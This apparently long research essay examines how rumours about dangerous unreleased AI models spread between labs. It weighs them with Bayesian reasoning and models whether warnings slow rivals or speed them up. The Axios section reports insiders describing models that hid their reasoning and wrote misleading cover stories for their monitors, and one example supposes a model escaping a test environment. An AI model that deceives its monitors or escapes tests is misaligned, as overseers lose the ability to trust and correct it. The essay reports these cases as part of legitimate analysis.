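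OpenAI's account seems plausible. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published their approach, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. No version of the rumour that Glazer and Buckmaster described included a method. But outsiders can't confirm the account without the agents' logs. If OpenAI is right, the news that someone had succeeded was enough to make it pursue the same goal, without any technical help.

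The sides also disagree about how much OpenAI's staff contributed. Bubeck told Alpöge that the model had needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says this was untrue and that a whole team had worked on the problem. In OpenAI's own account, staff moved agents between problems and passed the best ideas from one group to another. Bubeck says the team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and so couldn't have contributed much to the mathematics.

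The most bitter dispute is about credit. Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge's removal as an author because he worked at Anthropic, and then threatened Buckmaster's career. Bubeck says he never asked Alpöge to give up credit for his own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster should be lead author on a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He has apologised for asking why anyone would risk their career over such accusations, and says he withdrew the remark at once. No independent party has investigated. Alpöge didn't join the calls, and Bubeck says he felt he was negotiating with Anthropic by proxy. Two researchers at rival labs who want to discuss a dangerous model could face the same suspicion.

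### A proof is not a hazard

The Navier–Stokes case probably overstates how easily news of a dangerous model would spread. The pair were working privately on mathematics, and there is no sign that a lab's secrecy rules covered their result. People who repeated the story risked little more than embarrassment, whereas an employee who reveals a cyber test score may lose their job. But someone who learns of a hazard has a moral reason to tell others, which people gossiping about a theorem do not. The silence around most internal test results suggests that fear usually outweighs this reason, but we can't measure this.

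Even at the same speed, a rumour would often arrive too late. A rumour about Astra that took 17 days to spread would have arrived only 11 days before the model's release. If it had also been as inaccurate as the Navier–Stokes rumour, the recipient might have spent those days preparing for the wrong danger.

The truth also came out unusually fast, because both sides published proofs that a computer could check. A lab can't publish a similar proof that it has no dangerous model, so a false rumour that it has one could last much longer.

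### Q*

An earlier rumour did concern a possible danger. On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Some at the company linked the discovery to a project called Q*, which could solve mathematics problems at the level of a schoolchild. Reuters cited two unnamed sources but hadn't seen the letter. The Verge, citing another unnamed person, reported that the board never received one. A week later, Altman called the reports an "unfortunate leak", which suggested that some real information had got out but didn't show how important it was.

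Reuters reported in 2024 that OpenAI had renamed the project Strawberry. That September, the company released o1-preview, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said o1 solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for its earlier model GPT-4o. But OpenAI rated the risk as medium, below the High level in its safety framework.

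The reports were right that OpenAI had found a promising way to make models reason, and they came nearly ten months before anyone outside the company could test the result. They were wrong, or at least very early, about the danger. The sources were also speaking during a fight over who should run the company, when a frightening discovery would have helped explain why the board had acted. A listener could have learned the direction of OpenAI's research from these reports, but not whether that research had reached a milestone.

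### Claude Mythos

The warning about Claude Mythos was much more accurate, and it did not come from a friend or informant. Fortune revealed the model's existence on 26 March 2026, twelve days before Anthropic announced it on 7 April, after finding a draft blog post in a data store that anyone could search. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, called the exposure a significant security lapse. A few days later, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that close to 3,000 files had been exposed.

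The draft said that Anthropic believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. According to The Decoder, it described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of a coming wave of models that could exploit software flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic quickly confirmed to Fortune (2026) that the model was real and was "a step change" in performance. It was still unclear whether the model would be called Mythos or Capybara.

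Of the four cases, this one comes closest to an early warning of a dangerous capability milestone. The draft announcement named the lab and the type of danger, and it gave software companies 12 days to prepare before the official announcement. Because the text was Anthropic's own, nobody had distorted it in retelling, though a draft announcement is also partly advertising. It revealed the hazard, the lab's lead over its rivals, and that the model would be expensive to run, but apparently not how it was trained.

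Anthropic had given some customers early access to the model, and they were already testing it. Researchers at rival labs may also have heard about it from friends, but if so, they didn't say so publicly. The public found out because someone had left a data store open, which may not happen again.

### The Axios report

By November 2026, many employees were willing to talk to a journalist. In Mills' report on unreleased models, more than two dozen sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had trouble controlling their most advanced models in internal tests. Some described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought these problems could be solved, while others wanted the labs to stop training new models.

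The labs had already disclosed that they had stronger unreleased models. Anthropic did so in a report on 14 August, 102 days before the Axios article, and OpenAI did so alongside its Navier–Stokes proof, 77 days before the article. Anthropic called its model "Model 2" and said that staff used it heavily and that it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

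Anthropic had called Model 2 a "noticeable improvement", smaller than the jump from its earlier model Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Mills' sources described a much wider gap. Without measurements, a reader can't tell whether the labs had built much better models in the meantime or the sources were describing the same kind of model in stronger terms.

The article's new information was that many employees were alarmed. Two dozen people are harder to dismiss than one, though some may have been repeating what they had heard in the same internal debates. Rivals and officials could not learn from the article which model to worry about or what it had done in a particular test.

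In the article, OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. The labs had already taken these steps, so they don't show that the leak changed anything.

### The four cases compared

| Case | What was true | What outsiders heard | Delay | Route | Response |
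|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*, November 2023 | OpenAI had made progress on models that reason | A discovery that could threaten humanity | Unknown, but nearly ten months before release | Insiders to the press | Public speculation, and OpenAI carried on with the work |
| Claude Mythos, March 2026 | Anthropic was testing a model that it thought posed unprecedented cyber risks | The same, in Anthropic's own words | Unknown, but 12 days before the announcement | Files left open online | Anthropic confirmed that the model existed |
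| Navier–Stokes, September 2026 | Two mathematicians, one employed by Anthropic, had solved forced Euler with the help of AI | Anthropic had solved one or two Millennium Prize Problems | 17 days | Word of mouth, then social media | OpenAI launched its own effort and solved Navier–Stokes |
| Axios report, November 2026 | Both labs had stronger unreleased models | The models were far more powerful and hard to control, and many employees thought them unsafe to release | 102 days after Anthropic's own disclosure and 77 after OpenAI's | More than two dozen sources to a journalist | Both labs pointed to safety steps they had already taken |

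The table can't include cases where no news got out, so we can't use it to estimate how often informal networks give warning. It also omits any warning that one friend gave another and both kept private, and a successful informal warning might well look like that.

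## How far should a lab believe a rumour about a rival?

A rumour is good evidence if people are much more likely to spread it when it is true than when it is false. Nobody has measured either likelihood for AI labs, so the inputs to the calculations below are illustrative. The calculations still help work out which facts about a rumour matter most.

### The chance that anyone talks

Suppose n people know that their lab has reached a milestone, and each of them independently tells an outsider with probability q. As in Grimes's model, the chance that at least one of them tells is

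1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 2%, fifty people give a chance of about 64%, and eight people give about 15%.

But colleagues don't decide independently whether to talk. If a lab has just dismissed someone over a leak, all fifty will probably become more cautious at once. Suppose that half of labs are relaxed and each person there has a 4% chance of telling, while at the other half everyone is too frightened to say anything. The average is still 2%, but the chance that at least one of fifty people tells falls from 64% to about 44%. With 500 people the formula gives almost 100%, but the true chance is only 50%, because nobody at a frightened lab talks, however many people know.

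Grimes acknowledges that his model of leaks ignores how members of a group affect one another. He also suggests that fear can have the opposite effect. If a group lost members quickly, he expects the rest would panic and fall out, making exposure more likely. He had no data on this, and it isn't clear which effect would be stronger at an AI lab after a round of dismissals.

### Weighing one report

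Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It requires the hit rate, the false alarm rate and a prior, which is the probability of the claim before the evidence arrived.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a particular rival has reached a milestone without disclosing it. A friend who works there would pass on a warning 60% of the time if it had. The friend would also do so 10% of the time if it hadn't, perhaps after misunderstanding a test result. Now imagine 1,000 situations like this. The rival has reached a milestone in 50 of them, and the friend gives a warning in 30 of those. In the other 950, the friend gives 95 false warnings. Only 30 of the 125 warnings are true, so a listener who receives one should put the probability at 24%. As a formula, with p for the prior, h for the hit rate and f for the false alarm rate, this is

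hp / (hp + f(1 − p)) = (0.6 × 0.05) / (0.6 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) = 0.24

The warning raises the estimated probability that the rival has reached the milestone almost fivefold, to 24%, but it is still probably false. Undisclosed milestones are rare in this example, so even a fairly low false alarm rate produces more false warnings than true ones. A 24% chance is too low to justify accusing the rival of anything, but high enough to justify a precaution that takes little effort. If checking a test environment takes 1 unit of effort and would save 10 units if the rumour is true, the check is worthwhile at any probability above 10%.

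The friend's silence is weaker evidence. The friend says nothing in 875 of the 1,000 situations, and there is a milestone in 20 of those, so silence lowers the probability only from 5% to about 2.3%. Because the probability started at 5%, it couldn't have fallen by more than five percentage points.

The better a lab keeps its secrets, the less a listener learns from either a warning or silence. Suppose only eight people know, so the hit rate is 15%, but the false alarm rate is still 10% because people outside the project guess too. A warning then raises the probability from 5% to only about 7%, and silence lowers it to about 4.7%.

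### Three reports or one?

Odds make it easier to combine several reports. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. A warning is six times as likely if there is a milestone as if there isn't (60% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by six. One warning gives odds of 6 to 19, or 24%. Three independent warnings multiply the odds by 216 (6 × 6 × 6), giving 216 to 19, or about 92%.

The warnings are independent if, once we know whether there is a milestone, hearing one doesn't make the others any more or less likely. Reports from three people who each saw the test results might meet this condition. If all three heard the story from the same colleague, their reports should count as one, and the probability stays at 24%.

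A listener often won't know which situation applies. The table includes two cases where the three reports might share a source.

| What the listener has | Chance of this if there is a milestone | Chance of this if there isn't | Probability of a milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence from one friend | 40% | 90% | 2.3% |
| One report | 60% | 10% | 24% |
| Three retellings of one report | 60% | 10% | 24% |
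| Three reports, with a 50% chance of a shared source | 41% | 5% | 30% |
| Three reports, with a 10% chance of a shared source | 25% | 1.1% | 55% |
| Three independent reports | 22% | 0.1% | 92% |

Even a 10% chance that the three reports share a source lowers the probability that the rumour is true from 92% to 55%. Three people will independently make the same mistake only once in 1,000 times, but one person's mistake can easily reach a listener by three routes. So when three people tell the same false story, they nearly always got it from the same source, as may have happened with the garbled Navier–Stokes rumour.

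Financial news shows how often rumours are repeated. In *Rumor Has It*, Ahern and Sosyura traced press rumours about company mergers between 2000 and 2011 back to the first article on each. They found 2,142 articles about 501 rumours, or more than four per rumour. Some of the later articles may have added new reporting, but a reader who counted each one as a new source would have been far too confident in the rumour.

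People seem to make this mistake easily. In his overview *Rumors*, the psychologist Nicholas DiFonzo describes a Wall Street stockbroker who at first doubted a false rumour about the death of Vince Foster, an aide to President Clinton. He began to take it more seriously only because he had heard it several times.

### How accurate are rumours?

Early experiments suggested that retelling distorts a story. In the 1940s, the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman had one person describe a picture to a second, who repeated the description to a third, and so on. At each step they recorded what people added and left out. The accounts grew shorter, kept only a few details, and shifted towards what the tellers already expected. Tamotsu Shibutani's encyclopedia article *Rumor* reports that several other researchers repeated these experiments with much the same results.

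But in such a chain each person hears the story from only one other person, and has little reason to care whether it is true. Theodore Caplow studied rumours among American soldiers in the South Pacific during the Second World War, and reported in a 1947 paper that many became more accurate as they spread. The soldiers were in danger and wanted the facts, so they checked what they heard and dropped details that officers denied. News travelled along a few established paths, and people stopped listening to those who had been wrong before. Most soldiers also heard a rumour more than once, which let them compare versions. Numbers, however, still became distorted, so a listener should be especially wary of a test score that has passed through several people.

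A field experiment at a girls' school also found less distortion than the laboratory chains. Schachter and Burdick (1955), in *A field experiment on rumor transmission and distortion*, planted a rumour about stolen examination papers. In some classes, the school then had a member of staff interrupt the lesson and take a girl away without explanation. According to Bordia and DiFonzo, in *Rumors during organizational change*, students who saw this passed the rumour on at nearly twice the rate of those who didn't. The planted rumour was not distorted, but students came up with many more new rumours when the matter was important to them. Employees might do the same after a sudden pause in training like OpenAI's.

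The highest accuracy figures for rumours come from workplaces. DiFonzo and the management researcher Prashant Bordia surveyed employees and interviewed public relations professionals about rumours they had encountered at work. Rochester Institute of Technology's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them* summarises the result as "most workplace rumors are 95 percent accurate". Keith Davis, who studied office and factory rumours for 20 years, told Time that well over three-quarters of company rumours were accurate.

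These figures are probably too high for our purposes, because DiFonzo and Bordia relied on what people remembered, and people may forget rumours that came to nothing. For *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy* (2002), they also surveyed communications executives at Fortune 500 companies and heads of public relations firms about rumours they had dealt with. Rumours that were discussed more actively tended to be more accurate, which fits Caplow's findings, but this evidence also came from respondents' own experience.

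The reliability of a rumour also depends on how likely the event was beforehand. Workplace rumours often concern fairly likely events, such as job cuts during a reorganisation. If half of the events that employees speculate about happen, and 95% of the rumours about them are true, each rumour multiplies the odds by 19, from even to 19 to 1. For a milestone with a prior probability of 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, the same factor gives even odds, so a network that is right 95% of the time about job cuts could be right only half the time about dangerous models.

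Merger rumours are a closer comparison in one respect, because they often concern events that most companies don't experience in a given year. Ahern and Sosyura counted a rumour as accurate if the company named as a target received a takeover bid within a year, and 167 of the 501 rumours (33%) met that test. Newspapers have a reason to print exciting stories, though, and a friend at a rival lab may be more careful.

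None of these percentages is a hit rate, because they leave out the true events that nobody heard about.

### Why checking helps

Suppose a warning passes through five people, and each has an 80% chance of repeating its main point correctly. The chance that the main point survives is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If listeners catch and correct half of the errors by asking questions, each step succeeds 90% of the time and the chance rises to 59%. DiFonzo describes a supporting laboratory experiment, in which rumours passed along a chain were more accurate when each teller and listener could discuss them.

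Stable networks have a further advantage because their members care about their reputations. Bordia and DiFonzo write that people in long-term relationships are unlikely to risk seeming unreliable by passing on rumours they don't believe. But stability doesn't help much without a way to find out the truth. DiFonzo mentions a study of prisoners who exchanged rumours about which inmates were informing on the others. Once the group reached a consensus, it demanded that everyone accept it, correct or not.

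Friendships between researchers at different AI labs have some of the strengths of Caplow's network. The same people talk for years, and many have the expertise to notice when a story makes no sense. But a researcher usually can't ask a rival's managers about a secret model, as soldiers could ask an officer whether a rumour was false. If the rival never discloses the model, nobody finds out which friend was right, so people keep listening to unreliable sources. I expect these networks to do better than the chains in laboratory experiments but worse than an office grapevine.

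Excitement makes rumours less accurate. Shibutani compared many case studies and concluded that people judge rumours critically when they are only mildly excited. In a catastrophe, they use new channels and act on reports they would normally question. A warning about a dangerous model is most likely to spread in those conditions.

### People with a reason to exaggerate

The calculations so far assume that false alarms are honest mistakes. But people also spread rumours to impress or please others, or to get something from them, and Bordia and DiFonzo expect such rumours to be less accurate than those from people trying to establish the facts. An employee who wants to seem important may hint at an extraordinary new model. Someone recruiting a friend may do the same, because researchers like to work at the lab that is ahead. If a recruiter would say "you won't believe what we've built" 90%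 of the time when there is a milestone and 80% of the time when there isn't, hearing it raises the probability of a milestone from 5% to only 5.6%.

Resentment can distort a report too. Bordia and DiFonzo cite research in which employees who felt their employer had broken its promises were much more likely to spread damaging rumours about management, and did so for revenge. A researcher who left a lab on bad terms may know a lot about its models but may also describe them in the worst possible light.

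A lab could also plant a false story, for example to attract investors or to send a rival's researchers in the wrong direction. There seems to be no proven case of a lab doing this with a dangerous capability, but governments have planted false stories. Before attacking the Soviet Union in 1941, Germany spread rumours among its own people that it was about to invade Britain. Soviet intelligence picked up the rumours, which helped to mislead Stalin. People could repeat a lab's false story in good faith, as with the Soviet story about Sverdlovsk.

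Sources on opposite sides can have reasons to tell the same lie. In a Q&A with *Time*, DiFonzo suggested that rumours of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction may have come both from Saddam Hussein and from exiles who wanted American help to overthrow him. In AI, a lab's sales staff and its critics might both describe its new model as frighteningly powerful. Their agreement would be weak evidence if both groups would say this whether or not it was true.

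People can also understate a danger. Psychologists have found that people dislike delivering bad news and often hold it back. Bordia and DiFonzo cite one study in which people were willing to share negative information with a friend if it seemed useful, but not with a casual acquaintance. An acquaintance's silence is therefore even less reassuring than a friend's.

### What a listener can check

The most useful question is "How do you know?" If the friend saw the test result, the report counts as first-hand. If the friend heard it from someone else, the listener can try to trace the story back, as Ahern and Sosyura did with newspaper articles. Two reports count separately only if they come from different people who saw different evidence, or who at least judged the same evidence for themselves. If the listener can't trace the reports to their origins, it is safer to assume they share a source.

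A listener can also ask for a checkable detail. Merger rumours were more likely to come true if the article mentioned a takeover price, possible bidders or well-advanced negotiations. Articles with vague words such as "maybe" and "conceivable" were less likely to be right, as were those about famous companies. By analogy, a rumour that a model "escaped from this kind of test environment on Tuesday" deserves more attention than one that it "might be really dangerous", and a rumour about the best-known lab deserves extra suspicion.

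But detail alone proves little. Shibutani describes the rumours that followed the murder of a 15-year-old babysitter. People suspected a man who had employed her, and they kept adding details about his marriage and his absence from a party. A detail is useful if checking it would expose a false story. The friend may have promised to keep it secret, though, so the listener should ask only for what a safety check needs.

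The rival's response may not settle the matter. In February 1942, Allport and Postman asked about 200 college students whether American losses at Pearl Harbor had been greater than the government admitted, and 68% said yes (their paper is reprinted in Schramm, 1960, *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*). President Roosevelt then denied the rumours in a broadcast, but about 44% of students who knew of the speech still believed them. How much trust a denial deserves depends on how likely the rival would be to issue it if the rumour were true. "No comment" is almost no evidence either way if the rival says it about every unreleased model.

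Finally, a listener can look for signs that don't depend on anyone's story. A lab that has found a dangerous biological capability may advertise for biosecurity specialists. A lab preparing to automate its research may move computing power away from its products, and customers might notice tighter usage limits. Researchers may suddenly stop discussing their work, the kind of silence Flerov noticed when physics papers stopped appearing. All of these signs have innocent explanations, such as a new government contract or a shortage of chips.

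Suppose a burst of hiring is three times as likely if a lab has reached a milestone as if it hasn't. If one warning has already put the odds of a milestone at 6:19, the hiring raises them to 18:19, or about 49%. This works only if the hiring and the warning are separate evidence. If the rumour started because someone noticed the job advertisements, the listener has counted the same evidence twice.

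## Does a warning make rivals more careful or speed them up?

A lab that believes a warning about a rival's model has a reason to take care, because it may soon have a similar model itself. But the warning also suggests that the rival is ahead, which is a reason to hurry. A lab's decision to speed up its own research after learning of a competitor's advance is called pursuit.

In some economic models, everyone is safer if labs know how far their rivals have got, but in others this knowledge makes everyone less safe.

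### The Mythos announcement

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Fortune had found out about 12 days earlier. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon. It did not release Mythos to the public, but gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and Anthropic's competitor Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them.

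The announcement was also good advertising. Anthropic wrote that Mythos had the highest scores of any model yet on a variety of coding tasks, and listed the price partners would pay once their free credits ran out. Two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the presentation "fear-based marketing" in a podcast interview. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) takes the remark as a sign that a competitor can naturally see a safety warning as a boast. Other sceptics wondered whether Anthropic was restricting Mythos because it couldn't handle the demand, according to *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026). Anthropic said its only motive was safety.

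An announcement can be true even if it is also an advertisement. Anthropic described in detail three of the flaws, which the software's maintainers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details of the flaw. Attackers can't learn anything useful from the hash, but once the flaw is fixed and Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can check whether they match the code.

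OpenAI responded quickly to Anthropic's Mythos announcement, telling some of its investors that week that it had a computing advantage over Anthropic (Bloomberg, 2026). On 14 April it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which Willison (2026) took to be its answer to Mythos. But this was a variant of an existing model, adjusted for defensive security work, and its access programme had been running since February. Ding points out that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, and he warns against treating wider access for defenders as an attempt to catch up. The Mythos case therefore shows that a warning can contain news of progress, but it doesn't show that the news made a rival hurry.

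ChatGPT's launch is a clearer example of a rival speeding up. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022 and held it back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the lab was "worried that it would kick off an arms race", quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). In mid-November 2022, OpenAI heard rumours that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Altman told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as possible, according to four people cited by Daily Sabah, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. It had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023, so the rumour may have brought the launch forward by more than three months.

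The sources are anonymous and were recalling events from more than three years before. If they are right, Anthropic kept quiet to avoid a race, but word of mouth helped start one. Anthropic has also reacted to its rival's progress, as when Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models around late 2024 after seeing OpenAI's early success with them.

The ChatGPT rumour was about a product, and the rumour that prompted OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes was about a proof. Neither gave OpenAI a new reason to be careful. A warning about a dangerous model gives rivals a reason to be careful as well as a reason to speed up, and Ding models which has the stronger effect.

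### A lab that warns and a rival that watches

In Ding's model, Lab A tests its AI system and finds proof of a dangerous capability. It can publish a warning or keep quiet. The warning includes proof that the danger is real but not how advanced A's research is. Outside defenders use it to reduce the risk, for instance by patching software. Lab B sees whether A has published a warning, then either keeps to its planned pace or speeds up.

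When lab A warns lab B about a dangerous capability, B learns that rushing is riskier than it had thought. But B can also infer that A is probably well advanced, because advanced projects turn up dangerous capabilities more often. This inference makes speeding up more attractive if B can still catch up. Ding notes that if A's lead were too large to overcome, news of it would discourage B instead.

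The model uses these quantities, with illustrative values:

- q is the chance that a lab with a dangerous finding is well advanced (0.6).
- u is how confident B must be that A is well advanced before speeding up is worthwhile (0.4).
- K_H is what A loses from pursuit if it is well advanced (2), and K_L is what it loses if it isn't (1).
- b is what A gains from warning. It includes a lower chance of an accident that would hurt A too, plus any outside reward.
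- k is A's cost of preparing the warning, such as paying for independent checks. It is equally likely to take any value from 0 to C (5).
- x is the chance that B speeds up after a warning.

A value like u = 0.4 could arise if speeding up gains B 10 when A is well advanced and nothing otherwise. Money and other direct costs reduce B's payoff by 2, and accident risk reduces it by another 2 once B knows the danger is real. B then breaks even when it is 40% confident that A is well advanced, because 10 × 0.4 = 4.

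Lab A warns if the benefit, b, covers both the cost of preparing the warning, k, and the expected loss from pursuit. This loss is K_H x for an advanced lab and K_L x for a less advanced one, so the advanced lab warns if k ≤ b − K_H x and the less advanced lab warns if k ≤ b − K_L x. Advanced labs lose more from pursuit, so they keep quiet more often than less advanced labs with the same evidence of danger.

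B takes this into account. Suppose b is 2. If B never sped up, both kinds of lab would warn equally often, so a warning would leave B 60% confident that A was well advanced. B is indifferent between its two options at 40%, so it would want to speed up. But if B always sped up, only less advanced labs would warn, and B would have no reason to speed up in response. The only stable outcome is for B to speed up some of the time, just often enough that 40% of warnings come from advanced labs.

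Ding calculates the chance of pursuit as x = b/b†, where b† is the benefit at which B becomes certain to speed up:

b† = K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2 = 2.8

The table shows what happens as b rises. The last row uses two figures from Ding's numerical example, in which defenders cut the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points after a warning and pursuit raises it by 4.

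| | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that warn after a dangerous finding | 5.7% | 11.4% | 14.3% |
| Less advanced labs that warn after a dangerous finding | 12.9% | 25.7% | 32.1% |
| Chance that B speeds up after a warning | 36% | 71% | 89% |
| B's confidence, after a warning, that A is well advanced | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Average change in accident risk per warning | −1.6 points | −0.1 points | +0.6 points |

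Suppose a government doubles b from 1 to 2 by rewarding labs that report dangers. Warnings become twice as common, and each is twice as likely to set off pursuit, so pursuit becomes four times as common. B's confidence after a warning doesn't change, and the mix of advanced and less advanced labs issuing warnings stays the same. Someone who studied only the published warnings could therefore easily miss that the race had sped up.

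Real companies don't choose their research schedules at random, but they differ in how much spare computing power they have, and so in how much it costs them to speed up. When Ding allows for this, B's confidence rises slightly with b instead of staying fixed, and the other results hold.

When b is 1 or less, the model also has an outcome in which no lab warns, because every lab expects B to treat a warning as proof of a large lead. Ding argues that this outcome is unstable, because less advanced labs would be the most willing to warn, and B should realise that.

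### When voluntary warnings still help

Ding's most reassuring result is about labs that get no outside reward for warning and gain only because a warning makes an accident less likely to hurt them. If such a lab warns despite the possible loss of its lead and other drawbacks, the defenders' work must reduce the risk by more than rivals' pursuit of the capability is expected to add.

For example, suppose A would lose 25 in an accident. Cutting the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points is then worth 0.75 to A, so b is 0.75 and the chance of pursuit is about 27%. Pursuit adds about 1.1 points of risk on average, so each warning lowers the risk by about 1.9 points overall.

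A small reward for warning can improve on this, because A ignores the harm an accident would do to everyone else and so warns too rarely. In this example the best reward is 0.3, which raises b to 1.05. Once b passes 2.1, the average warning does more harm than good. A law requiring labs to publish every dangerous finding would be worse still, because B would be 60% confident after each finding and would always speed up, which adds 4 points of risk while the defenders remove only 3.

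These figures depend on the assumption that pursuit adds more risk than defenders can remove. If defenders could cut the risk by 5 points, a warning would leave everyone safer even if rivals were certain to pursue the capability.

A confidential channel can reduce the harm from pursuit. If A can alert defenders without B finding out, B has no reason to change its pace. Suppose b is 2 for a public warning and 1.8 for a confidential one, because a confidential report reaches fewer defenders. Then just over half of the advanced labs that report a danger do so confidentially. The chance of pursuit after a public warning falls from 71% to 10%, and the share of advanced labs that report their findings at all rises from 11% to 36%. In Ding's own example, adding such a channel makes the overall reduction in accident risk more than six times as large.

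This works only if the rival doesn't see the report. A report to a government agency could meet that condition, but one shared through the Frontier Model Forum would not, because the forum's members include the lab's rivals.

### When the rival doesn't believe it

In Ding's model, B never doubts the danger, but Altman's remark about marketing suggests that real rivals do. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, starts from that problem. Two labs each have a private warning system, and each decides whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. If a lab chooses which evidence to share so that a danger looks worse, its rival may stop trusting any evidence it shares.

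The paper also describes a "hysteresis trap", in which labs set too high a risk threshold for acting because they fear losing their place in the race. For example, two labs might each be willing to pause at a 10% risk of disaster if they had no competitor, but wait until 40% because they have one. Even if a warning completely convinced both labs that the risk was 25%, neither would pause.

A rival is most likely to believe a warning when it is close to being able to verify it independently. But a rival that can almost reproduce a dangerous result is probably almost as advanced as the lab that issued the warning, so it also has the best chance of taking the lead by speeding up.

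Even an actual accident might not persuade labs to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited disaster that shows everyone the danger. In a race where the winner takes nearly everything, its model predicts that a warning shot would have little effect unless it led to new rules, such as liability for harm, that changed what the labs stood to gain or lose. It could even speed up the race. For instance, a lab that trusts itself more than its rival might conclude that greater danger makes it more important to get there first.

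### Is it safer for rivals to know?

In 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that a race is more dangerous when competitors know one another's capabilities than when that information is private. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager use a model to show that this holds only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that even a small lead makes a lab very likely to win.

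Suppose full safety precautions lower a lab's performance by 3 points. If one lab has 10 points and the other has 4, the leader can take every precaution and still win, and the other lab gains nothing by cutting corners. If the scores are 10 and 9, either lab could win by skipping precautions. So revealing the scores makes the race safer if the labs are far apart and more dangerous if they are close. The added danger outweighs the added safety in a highly decisive race, but revealing the scores is safer on average in a less decisive one.

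The race between the leading AI labs seems close. Daily Sabah quotes Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, as saying that whenever Anthropic releases something, people bet that OpenAI will soon follow, and vice versa. But the race doesn't look very decisive so far. ChatGPT gave OpenAI a lead that Anthropic took about three years to close, and then Anthropic's coding tool put OpenAI on the defensive. A race to automate AI research could be more decisive, if the first lab to succeed can use its models to pull further ahead.

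Other models support openness more clearly. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. They race if the danger is low, but if it is high they hold back and let safety research keep up, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

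Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. Suppose safety research advances at half the firms' top speed. A firm that races for two months before anyone finds out gains one month's work at full speed. If it can hide for a year, it gains six months' work, so cheating is much more tempting.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, goes further and considers labs that publish all their capability research immediately. Without publication, a lab in his model accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the danger by at least

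N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ (kappa) measures how much arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the sum is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, most of which comes from the contest for the prize.

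If the labs publish everything at once, nobody can get ahead, so the second term disappears. Each lab's research also moves all of them forward together, so each takes the whole danger into account and the first term falls to r. The labs then accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25%, the same as under a rule that sets one pace for all. Such a rule lengthens the final stretch of AI development from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these numbers illustrate how the incentives work and are not forecasts.

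The models disagree partly because rivals learn different things in each. In Ding's model, the rival learns about a hazard but has to guess the size of the lead. In the model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, rivals learn the size of the lead. In Gan's model, labs share their methods, so none has a lead to protect.

The effect of a warning also depends on timing. In Ding's model, a rival makes one decision after one warning, so speeding up can only add to the danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep watching each other, so the threat of a race can stop either firm from starting one. A single rumour about a secret AI model is more like Ding's case.

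### When a friend delivers the warning

Ding's warnings are verified and contain no technical detail, whereas a tip from a friend at another lab is usually unverified and may include technical detail.

Doubt about a warning can keep a rival from speeding up. The rival in the example above gains 10 by speeding up if the other lab is well advanced. It loses 2 whether or not the other lab is well advanced, or 4 if the danger is real. Suppose the other lab has a 60% chance of being well advanced if the warning is true and a 10% chance if it is false. If P is the probability that the warning is true, the rival's average gain from speeding up is 1 + 5P and its average loss is 2 + 2P, so speeding up is worthwhile only if P is more than one third.

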